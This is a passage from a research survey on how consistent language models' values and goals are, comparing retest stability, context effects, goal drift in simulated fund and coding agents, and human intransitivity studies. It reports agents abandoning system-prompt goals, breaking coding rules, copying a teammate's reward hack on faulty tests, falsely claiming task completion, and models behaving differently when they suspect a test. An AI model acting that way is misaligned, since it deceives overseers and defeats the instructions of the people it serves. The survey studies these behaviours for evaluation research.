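A model can have one kind of stability without the others. For example, a trading agent might give the same answers each time it repeats a questionnaire, yet buy shares that its client ruled out earlier that day.

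### The same question in a new session

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, gave eight models thousands of forced choices, such as between security and independence, and repeated some of them three to four weeks later. Between 91.7% and 98.6% of the repeated choices matched the original ones, depending on the model. All the models ran at temperature zero, which makes matching answers more likely.

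Lee also had each model write five stories around the same conflict. All five led to the same choice in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. Five answers have more chances to disagree than two, so these figures can't be compared directly with the retest scores. If every story had the same chance of producing the model's usual choice, any two stories would agree about 81% to 87% of the time. The story therefore affects the choice, but less than it appears from the raw figures. Some of the stories may also have posed a different dilemma.

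Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. Each model's answers varied so little between repeats that the researchers could recognize the model from them. Switching languages changed the answers more than repeating the test did. The models also gave no valid answer to 17% of questions in English, compared with 9% in Chinese.

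### The same choice inside another task

Questions about values often come up while a model is doing something else. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues used. The models made these comparisons with no other task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But on average, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions in the school essay setting, but for none of them in the news, Reddit and no-task settings.

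Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set to zero. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. These ratios become unstable when the second utility is near zero. But the value of a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9 even when measured against a fixed prize of $1 million or $100 million.

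In a control experiment, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries while either the surrounding task, the wording or the temperature was changed. Changing the task caused a significant shift in 37% of tests, and rewording the question did so in 10%. Changing the temperature did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance.

One study reports that sensitivity to context seems to increase with capability. When the models ranked the 50 outcomes, 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's rank changes were significant, compared with 12% of Llama 3.1 8B's. But the average change was almost the same, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Llama's answers are probably noisier, so fewer of its changes can be distinguished from chance. Llama therefore looks more stable if we count significant changes, but not if we measure the average size of the changes.

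A different ranking may also be appropriate in a different setting, if the model is inferring what the reader of a school essay expects. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate such inferences from changes in preferences. Answer length matters too, as *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models express in short answers and in long ones.

### Values after a long conversation

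*Stick to your Role!* (2024) used two scores from psychology to compare the values models expressed after different conversations. The models played many characters, and each character answered a values questionnaire. Rank-order stability is high if the characters who care most about security after one conversation also care most about it after another. Ipsative stability is high if each character's values stay in the same order of importance. If a conversation about burglary makes every character care more about security by the same amount, rank-order stability stays perfect, but ipsative stability may fall.

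Self-report questionnaires can miss a change in a model's behavior. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters of different intensity. For the most intense characters, the models' self-ratings rose only 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18 of a conversation, while observers' ratings of them fell 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. Reading long political texts had a smaller effect on both models, though Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions. The changes also affected the models' actions, such as which tools they picked for a task.

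A model that changes its mind after hearing a good argument is not necessarily unstable. Geng and colleagues also chose safety requests on which the two models initially disagreed, and these may be more borderline than most. An equally long debate about something unrelated would show how much of the change comes from length alone.

### A trading agent with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested goal adherence with a simulated investment fund. The agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) set its goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then traded shares over a series of simulated quarters while receiving news articles and emails that favored the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch.

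They used two scores, both relative to a baseline run without pressure:

- The action score is the drop in the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share is 80% in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.
- The inaction score applies when the agent has to return to its main goal after pursuing a temporary one. It is the rise in the share of the final portfolio that still serves the temporary goal. If that share is 5% in the baseline and 35% in the test, the score is 0.3.

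Both scores count a result better than the baseline as zero, so chance can produce a positive average. If half of the runs were 0.1 better than the baseline and half 0.1 worse, the average would be 0.05 even if there were no drift.

Arike and colleagues ran each test with 20 random seeds on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. After 30 quarters, the action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain prompt to maximize profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a plain prompt to minimize emissions. Telling the agent to completely ignore the other goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

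In another test, the agent had to maximize profits for a while and then return to minimizing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Its action score was zero in all 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. When there was no outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no wrong shares. But the longer the temporary phase lasted, the more of its old shares it failed to sell, which a score based only on purchases would not have shown.

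The two tests rank the models differently. Under the plain prompt to maximize profits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than the two smaller models, with drift scores above 0.9 compared with 0.5 to 0.6. When the agents had to switch goals, Sonnet drifted least, and its scores were so low that Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models.

### Can a model inherit another model's drift?

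Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same fund to test models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their score combines purchases and failures to sell:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that fit the goal − money in shares that don't) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its money in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. The score can return to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio.

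All the models except GPT-4o mini had drift scores of practically zero after 30 quarters of pressure. But when they had to take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

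Recovery was harder after a 32-quarter temporary phase. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt included an instruction to use the whole budget, including shares the agents already held. Without that instruction, GPT-5 mini also failed to recover fully, so some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions.

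The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients first while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. In this setting, most models that took over from GPT-4o mini recovered well.

A model can also be wrong to keep the same goal. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through, Qwen and the non-reasoning version of Claude kept following the old one. Both models would have scored well on a measure of consistency alone.

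### When a model's values oppose its instructions

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. For each pair of values, such as efficiency and security, they tested rules favoring either side, with and without comments in the code that argued against the rule. They ran each of the four combinations ten times.

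When the rule put efficiency above security and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth task. It rarely drifted from security toward efficiency. But Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when comments argued that detailed user data was more useful.

One comment said that outside auditors had found a serious privacy violation and that the company could face large fines. A careful employee might also stop exporting personal data after reading that. The agent still broke its rule, but this is weaker evidence of an unstable goal than a change made for no reason would be.

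### When teammates cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents keep to a rule after seeing others break it. The agents, mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The rules prohibited code that merely satisfied the test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete honestly.

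When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. With no teammates' work to look at, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank, with rates of 39% and 32%. The effect therefore depended mostly on what was in the conversation, and the models did not change.

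An agent may have taken "accepted" to mean that the rule no longer applied. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. Most still copied the cheat, so permission was probably not their only reason. The cheat also gave them a way to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

### Drift, new information or forgetting?

A change of course can have several causes, and each calls for a different control.

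| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Repeat the task without pressure | The agent departs from its goal just as often |
| Unclear instructions | State the goal more precisely | The agent keeps to its goal |
| A missing instruction | Put the instruction back | The agent returns to its goal |
| Length alone | Replace the earlier work with meaningless text of equal length | The agent still departs from its goal |
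| Imitation of earlier work | Replace the earlier work with another model's | The agent follows whichever example it sees |
| New information | Give the same information to a fresh agent at the start | The fresh agent makes the same choice |

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows how to test whether a model breaks a rule because the instruction is missing. Many agents replace a long history with a summary, which may omit a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company". The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in a history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary left it out, and never when the rule was restored. The model broke the rule because it no longer had access to it, not because its goal had changed. The history was short, however, so the test doesn't rule out that a model overlooks a visible rule in a much longer one.

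Arike and colleagues tested the effect of length by replacing the temporary phase with one token repeated thousands of times. Most drift scores were well below those in the original test. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

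Giving the information to a fresh agent can show whether a response is due to the information itself or to the effect of a long history. It can't show whether the response is sensible, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand who may change the goal and which facts would justify an exception. For example, an email from an unhappy investor does not cancel the fund's instructions, but a notice from the company's lawyers might.

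An agent that has really lost direction may have abandoned its plan or lost track of which object the plan refers to. Arjmandi (2026) draws this distinction in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, a small study in which no agent completed a task.

### Success on long tasks

An agent can fail a long task while pursuing the right goal throughout. If it makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time and a 300-step task only 5% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that random errors can also become more common as a task gets longer.

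In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a fixed number of items from software projects. Claude Code and Codex completed many tasks with 50 items but only three of nine in each condition with 100. The paper counts repeated items, duplicate submissions and false claims of completion separately to explain such failures. An agent that submits the same item twice may have lost count, while one that stops early and reports success has given up the goal or wrongly believes it has finished.

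Average success can also hide rare breakdowns. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes got stuck in a destructive loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to the model's context window filling up.

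An agent's success can even be evidence that it abandoned its instructions. In Vaid's experiments, an agent could pass all the visible tests only by breaking the rule, so a higher pass rate meant more cheating.

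## How can difficulty and comprehension be held fixed?

A model's answer depends on both its preferences and how well it understands the question. More capable models usually misunderstand fewer questions, so they can look more coherent than weaker models with the same preferences.

### Perfect preferences, imperfect reading

Suppose a model always ranks tea over coffee and coffee over water. With probability e, it misreads a comparison and gives the opposite answer, and misreadings are independent of each other. If we ask about each pair once, a cycle can arise in two ways:

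- The model misreads only the comparison between tea and water, so it picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. The probability is e(1 − e)².
- The model misreads the other two comparisons but not this one, so it picks coffee over tea, water over coffee, and tea over water. The probability is e²(1 − e).

Every other pattern of misreadings produces a ranking, though usually the wrong one. The cycle rate is therefore

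e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e) × [(1 − e) + e] = e(1 − e)

A model with a perfect ranking has a cycle rate of 9% if it misreads 10% of comparisons, and about 2% if it misreads 2%. Better reading alone removes more than three quarters of the cycles, with no change in preferences. Mazeika and colleagues' figures imply a 2.5% rate for GPT-4o, which could come from a model with a perfect ranking that gets 2.6% of its verdicts wrong.

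Asking each question twice partly tests whether misreading explains a model's cycles. If the model misreads a question with probability e, its two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), the chance that it misreads exactly one of them. If e is the same for all pairs, the cycle rate should be half the disagreement rate, and a higher cycle rate would need another explanation. The test fails at temperature zero, where a model may repeat the same misreading every time.

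### A model that always picks the first option

A model that ignores the options and always picks the first one can get very different scores:

| How the researcher asks about each pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Once, in random order | Cycles in 25% of triples |
| Once, in the order of a fixed list | No cycles |
| In both orders, with the answers pooled | Every pair is a tie |

A model that always picks the first option will seem to have a perfect ranking if every pair is presented in the order of a fixed list, because its choices reproduce that order. Asking about each pair in both orders exposes the habit, but only if the researcher reports the resulting ties. If the scoring program breaks ties at random, the cycle rate goes back to 25%.

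*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave survey questions with numbered answers to three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In every set of questions, the models picked the first answer at least 94.9% of the time, so the study did not treat their answers as preferences.

Training can also create habits of this kind. The same study trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the survey answers of different groups of Americans, then gave them WinoGrande, a language test with two numbered options. The right answer was "1" on 51% of the questions, but the copies chose "1" on 13% to 95% of them. Two copies trained by the same method on the opinions of opposite groups differed by up to 65 percentage points in how often they chose "1". On MMLU, where the options have letters, the copies chose each option about equally often. The training had changed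 how often they picked a particular number, as well as which opinions they expressed.

### Checking that a model understands the options

One way to check comprehension is to ask a model directly about the difference the test relies on. *Incoherent Values?* did this with its seven-step ladders, and the models nearly always picked the better of two steps.

Poor comprehension explains little of the difference between models in that study. Ministral 3B picked the worse of two steps 9.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 with reasoning only 0.6% of the time, yet about 58% of each model's curves passed. Across the 15 configurations with both scores, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.15.

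However, the check is easier than the main test because it shows two steps side by side, which makes the difference between them stand out. In the main test, the model compares one step with an unrelated statement, so even a model that passed the check may overlook the detail that makes that step better.

A list of factual comparisons in the same format as the main test measures comprehension. If a model gets 5% of them wrong, independent misreading would produce cycles in 4.75% of triples. A 12% cycle rate in its moral choices would then need another explanation.

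Chawla and colleagues used the same procedure for two factual lists and two lists of judgments, so their data allow this kind of comparison. The table shows, in percentage points, how much further six models fell short of strong stochastic transitivity than the simulations predict.

| Model | City populations | Half-lives | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.7 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
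| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.4 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

Gemma 4's moral choices look three times as inconsistent as its answers about cities, but hardly more inconsistent than its answers about half-lives. Nobody knows which factual questions are as hard as the moral ones, so Gemma's result is ambiguous. DeepSeek's is clearer, because its moral choices are far less consistent than its answers to either set of factual questions.

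A model that knows nothing about a subject can also give consistent answers. Chawla and colleagues needed only one ranking to describe the answers of Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 about half-lives, but several for most of the other models. They suggest that a model with partial knowledge may switch between several rankings, while one with no knowledge may settle on a single uninformative ranking. A factual list therefore has to be scored for accuracy as well as consistency.

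### Grouping questions by difficulty

Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty when they studied error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies between attempts. They divided 5,700 MMLU questions into equal-sized groups by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning, and the smaller Qwen3 models tended to reason longer about the same questions. Reasoning length is therefore a plausible stand-in for difficulty.

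Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed about the same or rose with size. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy.

The difference comes from how fast the two parts of the error shrink. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. The following invented numbers show the effect:

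| Questions | Model | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Easy | Large | 0.05 | 0.025 | 33% |
| Hard | Small | 0.40 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Hard | Large | 0.20 | 0.16 | 44% |

In this example, the large model's answers vary less than the small model's even on hard questions. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias has fallen further.

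RobertM disputes the emphasis on the hardest questions. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, he points out that for Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. He thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise, and that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the "Hot Mess" paper's experiments.

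The Gemma 3 results follow the pattern Hägele and colleagues describe for Qwen3, so the two sides mostly disagree about how much weight to give the hardest group. That group matters most to anyone who expects future systems to work on hard problems, but it also has the weakest evidence.

The grouping may bias the results toward a rise. Qwen3 32B is used to define the groups and is also the largest model in the comparison. If it reasons longest about questions on which its answers vary, the hardest group will contain many questions on which this model is unusually variable. Sorting the questions with a model from another family would avoid this.

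Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the fall on easy questions, because they count as consistent errors and a strong model gets nearly all the other easy questions right.

### Longer and shorter attempts at the same question

Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. For each GPQA question, they split a model's attempts into those with more and less reasoning than the median. On SWE-bench, they split attempts by number of actions. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, and the difference was much larger than the effect of changing the reasoning budget.

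Average accuracy was similar for the longer and shorter attempts. If it had differed, the split might only have separated the successful attempts from the failed ones. Error-incoherence can still differ at equal accuracy if the wrong answers are more spread out in one group than in the other. Suppose a model makes 15 short and 15 long attempts at a question with four options, and gets eight right in each set. If all seven wrong answers among the short attempts are "B", their error-incoherence by the Brier score is 53%. If the seven wrong answers among the long attempts are three "B", two "C" and two "D", it is 69% by the same measure.

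But the effect could come from the questions rather than the models. On some questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. Any model would then give more varied answers after reasoning for longer. The correlation would still help predict which attempts will vary, but it would not show that long reasoning makes a model less coherent.

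To test this explanation, people or another model could write short and long arguments for each option and rate how plausible each argument is. The explanation would be less likely if the effect persisted on questions where long arguments support no more options than short ones.

### Matching the models

Researchers can try to match the models instead of the questions, so that the models differ only in the ability under study, but each way of doing this has a flaw.

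A researcher could equalize error rates by giving the stronger model harder factual questions until both models get 10% wrong, then compare their cycle rates. But the models would be answering different questions, and equal error rates don't imply equal cycle rates. Suppose a model ranks 20 cities by population correctly, except that it puts the largest one last. It gets 19 of the 190 comparisons wrong, or 10%, but produces no cycles. If it instead had an independent 10% chance of getting each comparison wrong, it would produce cycles in an average of 9% of triples. Real errors do cluster, as in Chawla and colleagues' data, where Qwen 2.5 14B was unsure where to place Louisville and DeepSeek-R1 14B was similarly unsure about Denver.

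Models from the same family, such as Qwen3 or GPT-5.4, usually have more similar training than models from different companies. But developers often train small models on large models' answers (distillation), so a small model may get some of its behavior from a larger one. *Incoherent Values?* conjectures that distillation could explain why GPT-5.4 Mini passed on more curves than the full-sized GPT-5.4.

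*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* provides some evidence that distillation can pass on values. Its student models, which had 1 to 3 billion parameters, learned only from their teachers' answers to language, knowledge and math questions, but they still shifted slightly toward their teachers' opinions. On the same survey questions, teachers with opposing opinions differed by about 63 percentage points on average, and their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. The experiment did not test whether consistency also passes from teacher to student.

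Reasoning before answering changes several coherence scores, so a fair comparison should hold the reasoning setting fixed. But different companies' settings don't correspond. Hägele and colleagues could choose "low", "medium" or "high" for OpenAI's models, while for Anthropic's they set a budget in tokens. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, have no reasoning mode. Turning reasoning off for every model makes the comparison more even, but few people use the newest models that way.

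*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) tested models at their default reasoning level and, where available, at one lower and one higher level. It also used three versions of the prompt. The results suggest that models that reason more might have more coherent risk preferences. Varying the reasoning level within each model shows how much of a difference between models could come from reasoning alone.

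When most models score near the maximum on an exam, the remaining differences are largely noise, which weakens any observed correlation with coherence. If half of the variance in exam scores were noise, a true correlation of −0.80 would appear as about −0.57. A harder capability index avoids this, but a model also needs to read well to score highly on it, so researchers can't tell from a correlation between the index and the cycle rate whether better reading or better-ordered preferences are responsible. They could measure each model's error rate on factual comparisons in the same format and check whether the correlation persists among models with similar error rates.

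### How far do wording and order change the answers?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models had to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some of their choices changed when the researchers swapped the patients' positions, shuffled the order of the cases, or removed the model's memory of earlier cases. But swapping and shuffling made little difference to how the models prioritized attributes such as age and drinking habits, or to how often they expressed indecision. A model can therefore be fairly consistent in its general priorities but inconsistent in its choices about individual patients.

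*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examined choices among items such as names, words and cities, and found that the prompt could activate or suppress a preference. The prompt also affected position bias. A prompt that biased choices toward the first option for names was likely to do so for cities too. Prompts phrased as commands seemed to bias choices more strongly toward the first option, while sentences with parentheses may have biased them toward the second, at least when the options were words.

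Presenting the options in both orders corrects for a model's bias toward the first option, but not for a prompt that suppresses the model's preference. If researchers test two models with a single prompt, a difference between them may arise only because the prompt suits one model better.

Using several wordings reduces this risk, provided that they mean the same thing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) used paraphrases of its basic questions as well as versions that changed the context. One of the context changes reframed a treatment program that saves 100 people, to test whether the model is susceptible to framing. An answer that changes with a paraphrase is fairly clear evidence of inconsistency, but if it changes with the context, the model may have noticed a relevant difference.

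Researchers should also score each wording separately before combining the results, because three wordings can each produce a consistent ranking and still give a cycle when pooled, as the three voters' rankings did. Weak models may misunderstand an unusual wording more often than strong models do, so adding wordings can widen the comprehension gap that researchers want to remove.

### When a model suspects a test

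A model that suspects it is being tested may answer differently than in ordinary use. Because a model can also notice a test without changing its answer, Anthropic looked in its models' internal activity for signs that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

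These audits did not measure circular preferences, but a similar effect would distort comparisons between models. If newer models recognize tests more often and answer more carefully when they do, their cycle rates could fall on tests without falling in ordinary use. Recognizing a test could also raise measured cycle rates, for example if a model that suspects a trick changes an answer it would otherwise have repeated.

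Researchers could hide the comparisons in ordinary work, such as writing an article. But Trhlik and colleagues found that the surrounding task changes how models rank outcomes, so a different score would not necessarily mean the model was less suspicious. Researchers could also keep the task the same and tell the model in some runs that the choice is a test and in others that it is real. The difference in scores would show how much the statement affects the model's answers, though a capable model might not believe it.

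## How consistent are people?

Whether a cycle rate of 5% is high or low for a language model depends partly on how people do on the same kind of test. Psychologists and economists have looked for circular and changeable choices in people since the 1950s.

### Gambles designed to produce cycles

The best-known experiment is by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, asked whether people can be led into reliable cycles, not how common cycles are. The main experiment used five gambles:

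| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighboring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances looked alike, and the better chance when they clearly differed. Someone who follows this rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

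Eight of 18 Harvard students showed this tendency in a preliminary session, and only they took part in the main experiment. They chose between each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. The first participant picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, d over e 85%, and e over a 85%. For six of the eight, the majority choices contained a cycle, and Tversky judged five of these results statistically significant.

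In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by three scores. Tversky kept the 15 of 36 students whose initial choices fit the expected pattern, and adjusted the applicants' scores to each student's habits. About 31% of triples were circular, more than coin tosses would produce. These students seemed prone to cycles and were given options designed to cause them, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate.

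### Cycles from changing rankings

Like a language model, a person may produce a majority cycle by switching between consistent rankings. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, derived a test from this idea. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 90% of the time and coffee over water 90% of the time. If each choice comes from some ranking, coffee is above tea at most 10% of the time, and water is above coffee at most 10% of the time. For at least the remaining 80%, the ranking is tea, coffee, water. This person must therefore pick tea over water at least 80% of the time. In general,

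P(tea over coffee) + P(coffee over water) − P(tea over water) ≤ 1

With up to five options, choice probabilities fit a mixture of rankings if and only if every triple of options satisfies this condition in every order. Someone who picks tea over water only 70% of the time fails the condition, even though their majority choices form a ranking. It is also possible to pass with majority choices that form a cycle, for example by picking tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea two-thirds of the time each.

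When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, six violated the condition at least once, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Even the first participant's choices could have come from changing rankings (p = 0.34).

They then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. The first set updated Tversky's prizes for inflation. In the second, all gambles had the same average payout, and in the third the prizes were goods such as coffees or movie rentals. For each student, they also took the first answer to every pair, then the second, and so on, and counted cycles in each round. This gives 200 triples per student and set, which convert to the following rates:

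| Gambles | Lowest student | Median | Average | Highest student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated Tversky gambles | 0% | 12.5% | 10.9% | 24% |
| Equal average payouts | 0% | 11% | 11.5% | 27.5% |
| Goods as prizes | 0% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 12% |

Only one of the 18 students significantly violated the mixture condition, and did so in both sets with cash prizes. That student had a cycle rate of 14.5% on the updated Tversky gambles. Another student had a higher rate, 24.5%, on the gambles with equal payouts, but those choices fit a mixture of rankings perfectly. A high cycle rate is therefore poor evidence that a person has circular preferences. Chawla and colleagues concluded the same about language models.

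In simulations with choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce, the test detected the violation 77% of the time on average. But Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that some mixture of circular preferences might also fit people's actual choices. Their model also allows a person to switch rankings between any two choices. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this with a model in which a person keeps the same preferences throughout a block of questions but sometimes answers wrongly. The two sides agree on the main empirical result. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists experiments by both among the recent attempts that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

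### Asking people the same question again

In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) asked 80 people the same 100 questions about pairs of gambles on two separate occasions. Harrison and Rutström (2009) point out in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory* that the resulting 200 answers per person were enough to fit a separate model of preferences to each person.

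*Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) measured how often people change their answers. In its first experiment, 155 people chose between the same 47 pairs of gambles four times in one session. A person's answers to the same question in any two rounds matched 80.7% of the time. An earlier study by Hey, using similar gambles, found 89.8% agreement between consecutive rounds.

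These reversals may be enough to explain many of the cycles. Under the rule for independent misreadings, the cycle rate is half the disagreement rate. Spicer and colleagues' disagreement rate of 19.3% would therefore imply cycles in just under 10% of triples, close to the 11% average for cash gambles in the table. The two studies used different people and gambles, so the match may be partly luck.

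People's answers became more consistent as the session went on, but came no closer to maximizing expected value or expected utility. Instead, people increasingly followed simple rules. A rising consistency score can therefore mean that someone has settled on a simple rule.

Some people also vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), Agranov and Ortoleva asked participants to choose between the same gambles three times, first with the repeats spread out and later in a row. When the repeats were spread out, 90% of participants changed at least one answer. When they came in a row and participants were told so, 71% still did. Most of this second group said they had changed their answers deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. Participants varied their answers almost only where neither gamble was clearly better. At least once, 29% of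 all participants paid a small fee to let a coin decide.

The language models that Lee retested after several weeks all matched more than 90% of their earlier choices. Spicer and colleagues' participants appeared less consistent even within a single session, but the results are hard to compare because Lee asked about values rather than gambles and ran the models at temperature zero, which has no human equivalent.

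### People with a budget

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave budget choices to a varied sample of 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at a different set of prices by clicking on a line on a screen. The two accounts were equally likely to be the one that paid out, and the researchers paid each person for one randomly selected round.

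The Dutch participants' average CCEI, the consistency score for budget choices, was 0.881. An earlier laboratory experiment with students and staff at Berkeley found an average of 0.954, even though it used 50 budgets, which makes the test stricter. On a similar task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.953, well above the Dutch average but almost the same as the Berkeley one. Whether a model looks more consistent than people can therefore depend on which human sample is used. These comparisons are rough because the score also depends on the prices in the task.

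In the Dutch sample, older people scored 0.051 lower than younger people on average. The gap between people with low and high incomes was 0.033, and the gap between people with low and high education was 0.026. Men scored 0.024 higher than women.

Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15% to 19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding income from earlier years barely changed the result. They interpret this as evidence that the score reflects a general ability to make decisions. Wealth could also raise scores, since wealthier people may have more practice at dividing money between investments.

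A consistent person can still choose badly. Someone who always puts every point into the first account gets a perfect CCEI, even when a point buys much less there than in the second. Since both accounts are equally likely to pay out, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, swapping the prices and amounts between accounts. A person who favors the more expensive account then contradicts their mirrored choices. With these added, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Researchers could apply the same check to GPT-3.5 and later models, whose near-perfect scores may come from a simple arithmetic rule.

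### Does a person's score carry over?

Among the 18 students, those with more cycles on the updated Tversky gambles also tended to have more on the gambles with equal payouts (r = 0.65). Their cycle rates on the gambles with goods as prizes were only weakly correlated with their rates on those two sets (r = 0.23 and 0.07). These figures are imprecise with so few people, and the low cycle rates on the goods gambles left little room for students to differ. Still, they suggest that a person's consistency on one kind of choice may be a poor predictor of their consistency on another.

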